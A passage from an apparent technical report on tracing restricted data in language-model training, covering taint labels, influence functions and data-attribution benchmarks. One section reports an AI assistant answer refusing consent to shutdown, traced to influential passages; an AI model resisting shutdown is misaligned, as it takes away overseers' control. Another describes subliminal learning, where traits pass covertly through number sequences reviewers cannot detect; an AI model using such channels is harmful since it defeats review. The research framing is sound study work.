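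Over-tainting is a problem at this level too. A job that briefly uses restricted data can pass the label to everything downstream, so Meta lets engineers stop a label when the result is no longer sensitive. These exceptions follow strict rules, and some need expert human review. The system also has trouble following data through general-purpose code, and Meta still keeps the data for some of these programs physically separate. This is Meta's own account of its system. A complete map of the data flows would reliably show which tables went into a checkpoint, but not which row influenced a particular answer.

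### Dropping labels that made no difference

If a retrieval system puts one document from A and one from B into the prompt, the strict rule labels the answer A+B even if the model had no need of B's. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, developed a way to relax the label safely:

1. Run the model with all the documents and record its answer.
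2. Choose a less restrictive label, keep only the documents it allows, and calculate the perplexity of the same answer.
3. If the perplexity rises by no more than a set tolerance λ, accept the new label and try still less restrictive ones.
4. Run the model again with only the permitted documents, and return this new answer with its new label.

Suppose an answer has a perplexity of 1.2 with both documents and 1.3 with A's document alone. If λ is 0.2, the system drops B's document, writes a new answer from A's and labels it A. If the perplexity with A's document alone were 4, the label would stay A+B.

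The last step makes the method safe. The search in steps 2 and 3 can make mistakes, and a malicious document might mislead it, which can make the answer worse. But the model writes the final answer without the excluded documents, so it can't copy or paraphrase them.

This guarantee doesn't cover one small leak. The choice of label depends on all the documents, including B's, and an employee cleared only for A can see whether the system returned an answer or withheld it. Because there are two possible outcomes, this can reveal up to one bit per question.

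The researchers tested the method on two Llama 2 models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 70 billion. They compared it with asking the model which documents it had used.

| Test | Success means | New method (7B / 70B) | Asking the model (7B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented personal details across 14 documents | Finding exactly the right set of labels | 86% / 86% | 2% / 13% |
| Conversations with a tool-using assistant | Relaxing the label, in 20 cases where that was possible | 85% / 95% | 45% / 80% |
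| Pairs of news articles | Relaxing the label, in 647 cases where that was possible | 57% / 39% | – |

The first result is impressive because each question had 16,384 possible labels. The method did worse on the news articles, which are more like real documents. About a fifth of the labels it relaxed left out a document that the correct answer depended on. The results were also very sensitive to λ, and the best value differed between datasets.

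The method doesn't carry over directly to training data. Removing a document from a prompt requires one more run of the model, whereas removing it from the weights requires retraining. Without retraining, no version of the model can rewrite the answer without the document's influence. The developer could estimate that influence instead, but a wrong estimate would release restricted information, with no final step to prevent it. A company with two projects could afford to train one model for each of its four labels and choose between them, but thirty compartments would require over a billion models.

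### Traits that pass through number sequences

Sometimes information passes from one model to another through text in which a reviewer could recognise nothing. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded badly formatted results, then fine-tuned a "student" that started from the same base model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student then generally named that animal as its favourite more often.

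The effect can be very large. When the teacher preferred Donald Trump, a student based on the Qwen model named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. Yet a simple statistical classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's number sequences from neutral ones, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing.

Other kinds of text can carry a trait too. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in all eight of its new fine-tuning tasks, though in summarisation a preference for whales transferred almost perfectly and a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary sentences, and the student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points. It rose by 18.1 points even when the sentences contradicted that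 preference.

But the effect is also fragile. van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in the model Ministral. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original preference for owls did not pass between models with different bases. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. It also depended on the student seeing the same standing instructions in training and testing. At the best adapter size, the student answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time with matching instructions, but only 12.9% with no instructions in the test, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. Even if the effect is an artefact of LoRA, it could still do harm, since LoRA is a common way to fine-tune.

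For restricted data, it matters whether knowledge can pass in this way, as a preference for wolves can. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to imitate a small random neural network, which no model could have learned about in pretraining. The student then trained on unrelated text, with digits and task-related words removed. The teacher's answers explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs and the student's explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. But the student learned about the network only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens. From the text alone, it learned the format of the answers and nothing measurable about the network.

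Ordinary text did pass on a skill the student already partly had. A student trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated requests improved its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. None of these experiments tested whether a single fact, such as B's launch date, can pass through unrelated text. The results for the random network suggest this would be much harder than passing on a preference, at least if the student sees only text.

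This matters for *synthetic data*, which is training data written by a model. Suppose the company's A+B model writes thousands of customer-service conversations, reviewers remove every mention of either project, and the company trains a public chatbot on what remains. Under the propagation rule, the conversations carry the A+B label because a tainted model produced them, and the chatbot inherits it. Reviewing the content might show that the conversations don't state any secrets, but it can't establish that they carry nothing from A or B, as removing the label would imply.

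Finding and removing the responsible examples is not yet a reliable alternative. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) found that scoring training examples by their influence worked for only some combinations of model and animal preference. Checking the student model after training may help more when the concern is a simple trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) identified nearly every student's trait from its weights, but a preference for an animal is much easier to detect than an unknown secret.

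A company can avoid most of this uncertainty by recording which checkpoint produced each synthetic dataset and giving the dataset that checkpoint's label. Synthetic data for a public model should come from a clean checkpoint, with no restricted documents in the prompts.

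## Influence: what the model would have said without the data

Influence is a matter of degree, unlike a taint label. One file can have a large influence on an answer and another file almost none.

Leave-one-out influence has an exact definition. Let D be the training data, z one example in it, and θ(D) the weights that training on D produces. Let f be a number that describes the model's behaviour, such as the probability it gives to "14 May" after the employee's question. The leave-one-out influence of z on f is

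LOO(z) = f(θ(D without z)) − f(θ(D))

If a model gives a budget figure a probability of 0.9, and would have given it 0.3 without a certain spreadsheet, the spreadsheet's influence is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. The minus sign means removing the spreadsheet makes the figure less likely.

The result depends on which f someone chooses. If f is the probability of the exact words "14 May", it would miss the advice to avoid the middle of May. An officer could add up the probabilities of all such hints, but would have to think of each hint first.

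Measuring this directly takes one new training run for every example. A company with 10,000 files would have to train 10,000 more models.

### Estimating a removal without retraining

An influence function estimates the effect of removing training data, using only the finished model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to machine learning.

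The derivation uses the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss for each weight, and the *Hessian*, written H, which describes how that slope changes as the weights move. With a single weight, the loss is a curve, and training moves the weight toward the bottom, where the slope is zero. The Hessian is then one number, the curvature, which is large in a narrow valley and small in a wide one. With p weights, the Hessian is a table of p × p numbers, because moving one weight can change the slope for any other.

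1. Training on n examples minimises the average loss R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ). Call the resulting weights θ̂. They lie at the bottom, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0.
2. Now give one example z a small extra weighting ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ). Each example already counts for 1/n of the average, so setting ε to −1/n removes z completely.
3. The bottom moves by some amount Δ. The slope at the new bottom is also zero, so ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
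4. For a small move, the new slope is roughly the old slope plus the curvature times the move. If H_z is the curvature of the loss on z alone, this gives HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) + εH_zΔ ≈ 0.
5. Both ε and Δ are small, so their product is much smaller than the other terms. Dropping εH_zΔ leaves HΔ ≈ −ε∇L(z, θ̂).
6. Solving for Δ, with ε = −1/n, gives Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

To get the change in f, multiply this move by the gradient of f:

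change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The small ᵀ means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Koh and Liang's definition leaves out the 1/n and reverses the sign, because it describes adding weight to an example.

The Hessian converts a change in the weights into a change in slope. Here we know the change in slope, which comes from losing z's pull, and need to find the change in the weights, so the formula uses the inverse of the Hessian. For a single weight, this means dividing by the curvature, just as a spring's stretch equals the force divided by its stiffness. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian's role as the "resistance" of the other training points. One memo's pull hardly moves a weight that thousands of documents hold in place, but it can move a weight a long way if few other documents use it.

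This takes much less computation than retraining. The term H⁻¹∇f doesn't depend on z, so software can compute it once for each answer. Each training example then requires only a gradient and a multiplication.

Koh and Liang tried the formula on a simple model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They started with about 20,000 patients' records and removed those of 20 children who had not returned, leaving four children, three of whom had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many children. When they applied the formula to one of these mistakes, the four remaining children's records were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential record.

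### Removing 8 from 2, 4, 6 and 8

A simple example is a model with a single weight θ, trained on the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8. The loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)², so the gradient is θ − z and the curvature is 1. The average gradient over the four numbers is θ − 5, so training ends at their mean, θ = 5.

To remove 8, the formula uses its gradient, 5 − 8 = −3:

Δ ≈ ¼ × 1⁻¹ × (−3) = −0.75

The estimate is therefore 4.25. The true mean of 2, 4 and 6 is 4.

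The missing 0.25 comes from step 5, which dropped the term εH_zΔ. Here εH_z is −¼ × 1, so the curvature after the removal is ¾. Dividing −0.75 by ¾ gives −1, the exact answer. In terms of the spring, the formula removes the pull of the number 8 but not its stiffness.

When one number is removed from a mean of n numbers, the formula gives (n − 1)/n of the true change. That is three quarters here but 99.9% with a thousand numbers, so the error hardly matters for one file in a large collection, but it matters when someone removes a large share of the data. Without 6 and 8, the true mean falls from 5 to 3. The formula adds −0.25 for the 6 and −0.75 for the 8, so it predicts a fall of 1, to 4, which is only half of the true change.

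### Assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation relies on three conditions, all of which the mean meets. Its loss is *convex* (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), training reaches that point, and the same data always produce the same result.

A neural network's weights can move in some directions without changing the loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. In other directions the curvature can be negative, which makes the formula move the weights the wrong way. The usual fix, called *damping*, adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction.

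Developers also usually stop training before reaching the bottom, because continuing costs money and can make the model worse on new text. The slope is then not zero, although step 1 requires it to be. Finally, the starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random, so there is no single model that the company would have had without memo 1.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the gap between the formula and actual retraining into five parts. Two are calculation errors, which arise because the formula replaces a curve with a straight line and software only approximates H⁻¹, and both were small. The three larger parts arise because the formula starts from the finished model instead of fresh weights, damping holds the weights near their current values, and training stopped early.

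Bae and colleagues therefore argue that the formula estimates something else, which they call the *proximal Bregman response function*. It is the set of weights θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ D(new prediction on zᵢ, old prediction on zᵢ) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

with ε = 1/n. Here θˢ stands for the finished weights, and D, a Bregman divergence, measures how far a prediction has moved. The middle term makes the model worse on z. The other two keep its predictions on the training data and its weights close to what they were. On five networks that recognised handwritten digits, the formula's estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with this quantity, but only −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch.

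Bae and colleagues consider this good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less satisfactory for restricted data, because the old predictions come from a model that trained on the memo. If the memo changed the model's predictions on a hundred other documents, the first term preserves those changes. The estimate then leaves out some of the indirect effects that a taint label would cover and that retraining without the memo would remove.

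### Comparing many training runs

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, start from the randomness instead of treating it as a nuisance. If training is random, a dataset determines a probability distribution over models, and an example's influence is the difference it makes to that distribution:

influence of z = distance(results of f with z, results of f without z)

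The distance between the two distributions can be the difference between their averages, but other measures are possible. In a small demonstration with one input variable, removing one example shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions far more uncertain, so it changed the distribution more. A measure based on averages would have understated the second example's influence.

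They describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". Suppose the trained model reveals a date in 60% of training runs that include a certain memo and in 55% of runs that leave it out. Comparing one run of each kind would give the company almost no information about the memo's effect. It would need about 780 runs of each kind for the difference to be twice its standard error.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give the influence function a better justification than the original one. They prove that tracking an example's effect through a long enough training run leads to the same formula, apart from movement in directions where the loss is flat. The proof doesn't require a convex loss, but it assumes that the steps shrink over time and the run settles in a valley of the loss. A large model's training may stop well before it settles.

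A distribution describes a training procedure, so it is useful to a company deciding whether to include a file in its next model. Differential privacy limits in advance how much including the file can change that distribution. But a security officer has to explain one answer from one model. For this case, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) defines influence with the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice held fixed, so the effect of removing a memo is a single number.

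That number may not hold for any other run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, scored blocks of training text by their influence on small models that were learning arithmetic. When they changed the random seed or another training setting, the new ranking of the same blocks correlated with the old one at 0.09 at most. Patterns for whole kinds of text, such as worked examples, did carry over. An officer who correctly finds that a particular file mattered to this model could therefore be wrong to expect the same of the next model trained on the same files.

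### Making the estimate affordable

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, which is far too large to store, let alone invert. *Data attribution* methods, which score training examples by their contribution to a model's behaviour, avoid this problem in several ways.

**Gradient similarity** scores a training example by how closely its gradient matches the answer's gradient, that is, by whether training on one would also help with the other. TracIn adds up such scores over checkpoints from the training run. The method is simple, but it leaves out the Hessian, so it ignores how much changing each weight would raise the loss on other documents. Suppose an answer depends equally on two weights, one with curvature 10 and one with curvature 0.1. A common template has a gradient of 1 on the first weight, and a rare memo has a gradient of 0.5 on the second. Gradient similarity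 scores the template 1 and the memo 0.5. Dividing by the curvature gives 0.1 and 5, so the memo has fifty times as much influence as the template.

**Projected gradients** save storage. A gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so TRAK and TrackStar compress each one with a random projection, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. The compressed gradients are small enough to make a rough curvature correction practical. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that TrackStar bases its correction on how the compressed gradients vary together. TrackStar also scales every gradient to the same length so that a few very large ones don't dominate. After this scaling, the scores can rank documents but no longer estimate how much an answer would change.

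**Kronecker-factored curvature** keeps more of the Hessian by assuming that it has a simple structure. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) adapted the best-known version, EK-FAC, to language models. EK-FAC treats layers as independent and drops the Hessian entries that link them, so it can't represent how layers affect each other. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its own part of the Hessian still has 10¹² entries. EK-FAC approximates this part using two tables of a million entries each, one for the inputs and one for the gradients at the outputs, plus a million correction factors. It still estimates the response function that Bae and colleagues described, not the effect of retraining.

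**Following the training run** avoids the assumption that training reached the bottom. If training used z at step t and ended with weights θ_T, removing z from that step changes f by about

η ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ (I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH_{t+1}) ∇L(z, θ_t)

where I leaves a vector unchanged and each factor (I − ηH) describes what one later step does to a small difference between two runs. The earlier model with two weights shows this at work. B's example moved the weights by (1, 0). The first public example turned that difference into (0.5, −0.5), and the second turned it into (0.5, −0.25), which is exactly the gap between the two runs in the earlier table. The calculation includes the indirect effects of B's example on what the model learned from public data.

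The formula is hard to apply because it needs the curvature at every step. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature as constant within each. The formula also has to match the real training method. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these methods assume the simple update rule above, whereas developers nearly always use AdamW, which adjusts each step according to earlier gradients. The paper derives a version for AdamW that came closer to the real effects in every setting tested.

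MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, working backwards through the whole training run from the answer to the data. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, each answer takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one answer from a small image model, this was much faster than TRAK or EK-FAC, which have to process the training data first but can then reuse the work. For a thousand answers, MAGIC would need as much computation as several thousand training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by running a few well-chosen mixtures of answers through the calculation and estimating the individual scores from the results.

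MAGIC also requires complete records of the training run, and a small change to the data must have a predictable effect. In many ordinary runs, the effect is unpredictable at the start. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore treat the weights after the first few hundred steps as the starting point, so they don't measure the influence of the data used in those steps. This matters little if the restricted files come later, as they do when a company fine-tunes a pretrained model on them.

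Long runs cause another difficulty. In a model with 86 million weights, Lee and colleagues found that the quantity MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁵³ over the run's 30,518 steps, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can only represent numbers up to about 10³⁸. Nearly 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the growth made the scores finite, but they barely predicted the results of retraining. Computing scores over windows of up to a hundred steps worked much better, but each window covers only the data the model saw during those steps.

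### The 2023 search in large language models

Before 2023, researchers had applied influence functions only to models with up to about 300 million weights. Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used EK-FAC to apply them to language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights.

EK-FAC made the curvature practical to compute, but the researchers still needed a gradient for every candidate training passage. Searching all the pretraining data for one answer would have cost about as much as pretraining, which they estimated in the millions of dollars. They tried keeping only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the answer, but this misses any influence that doesn't depend on shared words. They also compressed the gradients for dozens of answers so that one pass through part of the data would cover them all.

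In one of the answers, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. In the smallest model, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but were otherwise unrelated. In the largest, the top passage was science fiction about a ship's computer that pleads with its crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) also reports that English passages influenced Korean and Turkish translations of the answer, much more strongly in larger models. A search for matching words would miss these thematic and cross-language influences.

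A small fraction of the passages accounted for most of the influence, yet even the top ones contributed much less than the information in a typical sentence. The models therefore did not seem to be reciting a few passages. But the behaviours studied were mostly general ones with many sources, and the result could well be different for a date that appears in only two memos.

A passage had real influence only if the phrase related to the question came before the phrase related to the answer. In the reverse order, its influence fell almost to zero. If the same holds for the company's model, a memo that reads "Project B launches on 14 May" would score highly for a question about B's launch. A memo that reads "On 14 May we launch project B" might hardly score at all, although a human reader would call both memos a source.

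These results are limited because Grosse and colleagues studied pretrained models, even though the assistant was later fine-tuned. They also left out the attention layers, which pass information between words, and could search only part of the training data.

### Two memos, one launch date

Even perfect measurement of leave-one-out influence would not solve the problem of the two B memos. Suppose the company could retrain the model as often as it liked, and the model's probability of giving B's launch date came out as shown in the middle column. The right-hand column describes a different pair, in which memo 1 says the launch is 30 days after a trade fair and memo 2 gives the date of the fair.

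| Memos in the training data | Either memo is enough | Both memos are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Memo 1 only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Memo 2 only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| **Fall after removing one memo** | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| **Fall after removing both** | 0.92 | 0.92 |

When either memo is enough, the two scores add up to only 0.04, although the total fall is 0.92. When both are needed, the scores add up to 1.84, twice the total fall. Lawyers know the first problem from cases where two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Concluding that neither fire was responsible is plainly wrong.

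Office data is normally redundant because people copy the same fact into emails, slides and minutes. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) gives a small example with several clusters of similar points, in which only the point that had a cluster to itself had any leave-one-out value.

Influence functions have the same problem. Once the model has learned the date from both memos, it predicts the date in each memo well, so the gradient there is small and so is the score. The exact derivative in MAGIC doesn't help either, because it predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up the individual scores. TracIn might do better because it uses early checkpoints, from before the model had learned the date, when training on either memo would have made the date much more likely. But its score then no longer estimates what would have happened without the memo.

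### Removing groups and sharing credit

Measuring *group influence*, the change after removing several examples together, gives the right result for the two memos, a fall of 0.92. But it is hard to know which files to group. Among 10,000 files there are almost 50 million pairs, and if a third file also has the date, removing any pair will show no effect. An officer could search for files that mention 14 May and remove them all, but the search would miss one that says "the second Thursday in May".

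*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation. It adds a term for the interaction between each pair of examples to their individual scores. For the two memos, this term would have to supply the missing 0.88. The method predicted the effects of removing groups better than earlier influence methods did. However, a correction for pairs may miss a fact that appears in dozens of files.

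*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, share out the total effect instead. Imagine adding the examples to the training data one at a time in a random order, and crediting each with the change it makes when it arrives. An example's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. When either memo is enough, memo 1 adds 0.90 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second:

½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0.02 = 0.46

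Memo 2 also gets 0.46, and the two add up to 0.92. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) notes that, among the methods it compares, only Shapley values satisfy any formal fairness conditions. This makes them attractive for deciding how to pay people for their data.

They are less suited to finding a leak. When both memos are needed, each adds nothing if it comes first and 0.92 if it comes second, so each again gets 0.46. But removing one memo would protect the secret in this case and do almost nothing in the other. Each copy's credit also shrinks as the number of copies grows. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that redundant points equally split the value of what they cover. If a hundred emails gave B's launch date, each would get about 0.009, and an officer who looked only at high scores would miss them all.

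Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a model for every subset of the data. That means 256 models for eight files and over a billion for thirty. Sampling only some of the orders in which files can be added reduces this but still takes many training runs. *f-INE* (2025) describes earlier work in which random variation in training made the resulting rankings highly inconsistent. The Banzhaf value, which gives every subset equal weight, is more stable. Another variant estimates Shapley values within a single training run.

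Treating each security domain as one group makes the calculation far smaller. The company could train one model without any of B's files and ask it the same question. This would show whether B's files as a whole made the difference, however many memos contain the date, provided the company repeated the runs enough times to allow for randomness. A company with thirty projects would need thirty such models, plus repeats, and the problem of the two memos would return if a fact appeared in two projects' files. The comparison would also identify only the project, so the officer would still have to find the memos within it.

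## How well attribution methods find the responsible data

An officer who asks which files were responsible for an answer could mean two things. A file *causes* an answer if the model would have answered differently without it. A file *supports* an answer if it contains the information in the answer. Memo 1 supports B's launch date because it states the date, but removing it changes almost nothing while memo 2 remains. Fifty old announcements of other launches might make the model much more likely to answer with a date, even though none of them mentions B. The officer can look for support to find where a secret appears in the files, and for cause to learn what removing a file would do. Researchers have tested attribution methods against both, and a method that does well on one can do badly on the other.

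### Searching for matching text

The simplest way to look for support is to search the training data for the answer's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the largest of them, that means 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The tool works in four steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word somewhere in the training data.
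2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To judge this, it multiplies together how common each token is in the training data and prefers the lowest results.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search.

The search is fast because the software has already sorted every position in the training data by the text that follows it, so it can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

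BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Suppose 2,000 of a company's 10,000 files contain the word "launch" and only four contain B's code name. In the basic version of the formula, "launch" has a weight of log(10,000/2,000), or about 1.6, and the code name has a weight of log(10,000/4), or about 7.8. BM25 also adds less to the score for each further repetition of a word and lowers the scores of long documents. It doesn't use the model, so it would rank the files the same way if the model had never trained on them.

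A match between a model's output and its training data can't prove that the matching text caused the output. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an OLMo model solves a competition maths problem and writes a step calculating the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. The same step appears word for word in its training data. The match would look the same whether the model memorised that step or learned to do such calculations from thousands of others and arrived at the same line.

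A match doesn't prove that the document supports the output. The words "launches on 14 May" could come from a memo about another project, or from one that denies the date. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the tool's results as causes or as supporting evidence. When they had GPT-4o rate the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, the top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. The absence of a match is also only weak evidence that a file wasn't the source, because a model can reword the file's contents.

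### Tracing facts in pretraining data

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) measured how well attribution methods find both text that states a fact and text that causes a model to produce it. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens of web text and tested it on 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. For each fact, the methods ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, of which only two or three on average stated the fact. In a second test, the methods ranked all 365 million passages in the model's training data.

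The researchers measured support by checking whether a passage that stated the fact came near the top of the ranking. They measured cause by training the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten passages and recording how much the probability of the right answer rose. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while TrackStar, the gradient method introduced in this paper, was better at finding passages that raised the probability. Many of the passages that raised the probability didn't contain the fact, but mentioned one of the names or stated the same kind of fact about something else.

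The test of cause has a weakness because adding a passage at the end of training isn't the same as removing it from the start. Adding it at the end also favors gradient methods, whose scores approximate the effect of a single training step. But testing removal would have required the researchers to pretrain the model again for every passage.

They also showed how much a result can depend on the number of candidates. On an easier version of the test, with 300 wrong sentences per question, the older method TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401. This measure gives 1 if the first supporting sentence is ranked first, ½ if it is second, ⅓ if it is third, and so on. Against all 19.6 million sentences, TRAK's score fell to 0.001. A method that works on a small set of files may therefore be useless on a whole pretraining collection.

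*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), by Ruis and colleagues, applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, using fewer than a hundred questions and searching only a sample of the pretraining data. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, a document that supported the fact was among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. An investigator who read all 500 documents would often find none that stated the answer. The scores could still be right, because documents can influence an answer without stating it, but only retraining the model could show whether they did.

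Chang and colleagues found that as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion weights and trained on more text, the passages that most influenced their answers more often stated the relevant fact. If this continues, the most influential passages for a very large model might usually state the fact.

### Training with and without the data

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to find which answers depended on which data. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each model, they trained a second one on the same text without the sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern or a particular fact. They kept only the questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, because those correct answers had probably depended on the removed sentences.

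Each question paired a correct sentence with a wrong one, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany". The researchers scored each of about five million training sentences by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the wrong one. Precision is the share of the ten highest-scoring training sentences that had the property. The table gives the best results of three influence methods for the models trained on the most text.

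| Property | Correct and incorrect example | Precision in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity word | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% |
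| Facts, in a mixed public collection | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | The same kind | 26% |

Most of the sentences that counted as misses were related to the example being traced. For "the boy hurt himself", a method might pick "the boy hurt his knee", from which a model could learn something about the same pattern. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Other misses were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short sentence.

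No method was best at everything. K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, did best on grammar and TrackStar did best on facts, while plain gradient similarity was always the worst of the three. BM25 found the reflexive pronouns perfectly, because the right sentences all contain a word like "himself". It did worse than the influence methods on facts, partly because the test subtracted the wrong sentence's score. This canceled the words that the two sentences share and left BM25 with only "France" to match. When the researchers scored only the correct sentence, as an officer would have to, BM25 improved substantially.

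The removal experiment may matter more for deletion than the scores do. The researchers removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names in a fact, plus sentences with only one of the names unless that name was very common. They tested 3,221 facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in Wikipedia. The model trained on the full text got 20.5% of them right, or about 660. The model trained on the filtered text still got about 60% of those right, failing on only 261, even though the sentences that stated them had been removed. In the mixed collection, the full model got about 113 of 601 facts right, and the filtered model failed on 52 of those.

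A model could get such a fact right by inferring it from related facts or by favouring common answers. The filter may also have missed some mentions, and the test was multiple choice, with an average of about 32 options per question. A secret launch date would be harder to guess. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind, so variation between training runs could explain some of the losses. Still, a model can often get a fact right without the file that states it.

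### Tests that take away the shared words

BM25's strong results depend on questions and documents that use the same words. In *DATE-LM*, a set of standard tests for attribution, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this overlap by replacing names in the supporting passages with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that the passages stated consistent falsehoods. The table shows the average share of supporting passages that each method placed in its top 50.

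| Method | Pythia, 1 billion weights | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 30.5% | 23.6% | 31.3% |
| Similarity of the model's internal states | 37.6% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Gradient similarity | 49.3% | 58.4% | 62.6% |
| LESS (gradients adjusted for the training method) | 50.0% | 57.3% | 49.1% |
| EK-FAC | 46.5% | 48.5% | Not tested |

BM25 came last on the two smaller models and second to last on the largest. The worst method on the largest model was gradient similarity without scaling the gradients to the same length, which found only 22.6%. The more elaborate gradient methods were not reliably better than plain gradient similarity. Comparing the model's internal states was nearly as good on the largest model and took much less computation.

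Superficial resemblance can mislead these methods too. In another test, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than a hundred unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. On a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, similarity of internal states scored 0.989 with the 8-billion-weight model. When the researchers added unsafe requests paired with safe replies, the score fell to 0.585. The best separate safety classifier fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. A memo that resembles the leaked one in topic and style but lacks the secret could cause the same kind of mistake.

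In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested how well attribution methods find the source of a model's answer. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist, then trained nine models on them, each with 1 to 8 billion weights. For each article they also wrote paraphrases, which counted as correct sources, and "anti-documents", which kept the topic, the name and much of the wording but left out or changed the facts needed for the answers. Given a model's answer to a short question, a method had to find a correct source. Some questions were plain, and others were wrapped in role play, irrelevant text or indirect wording.

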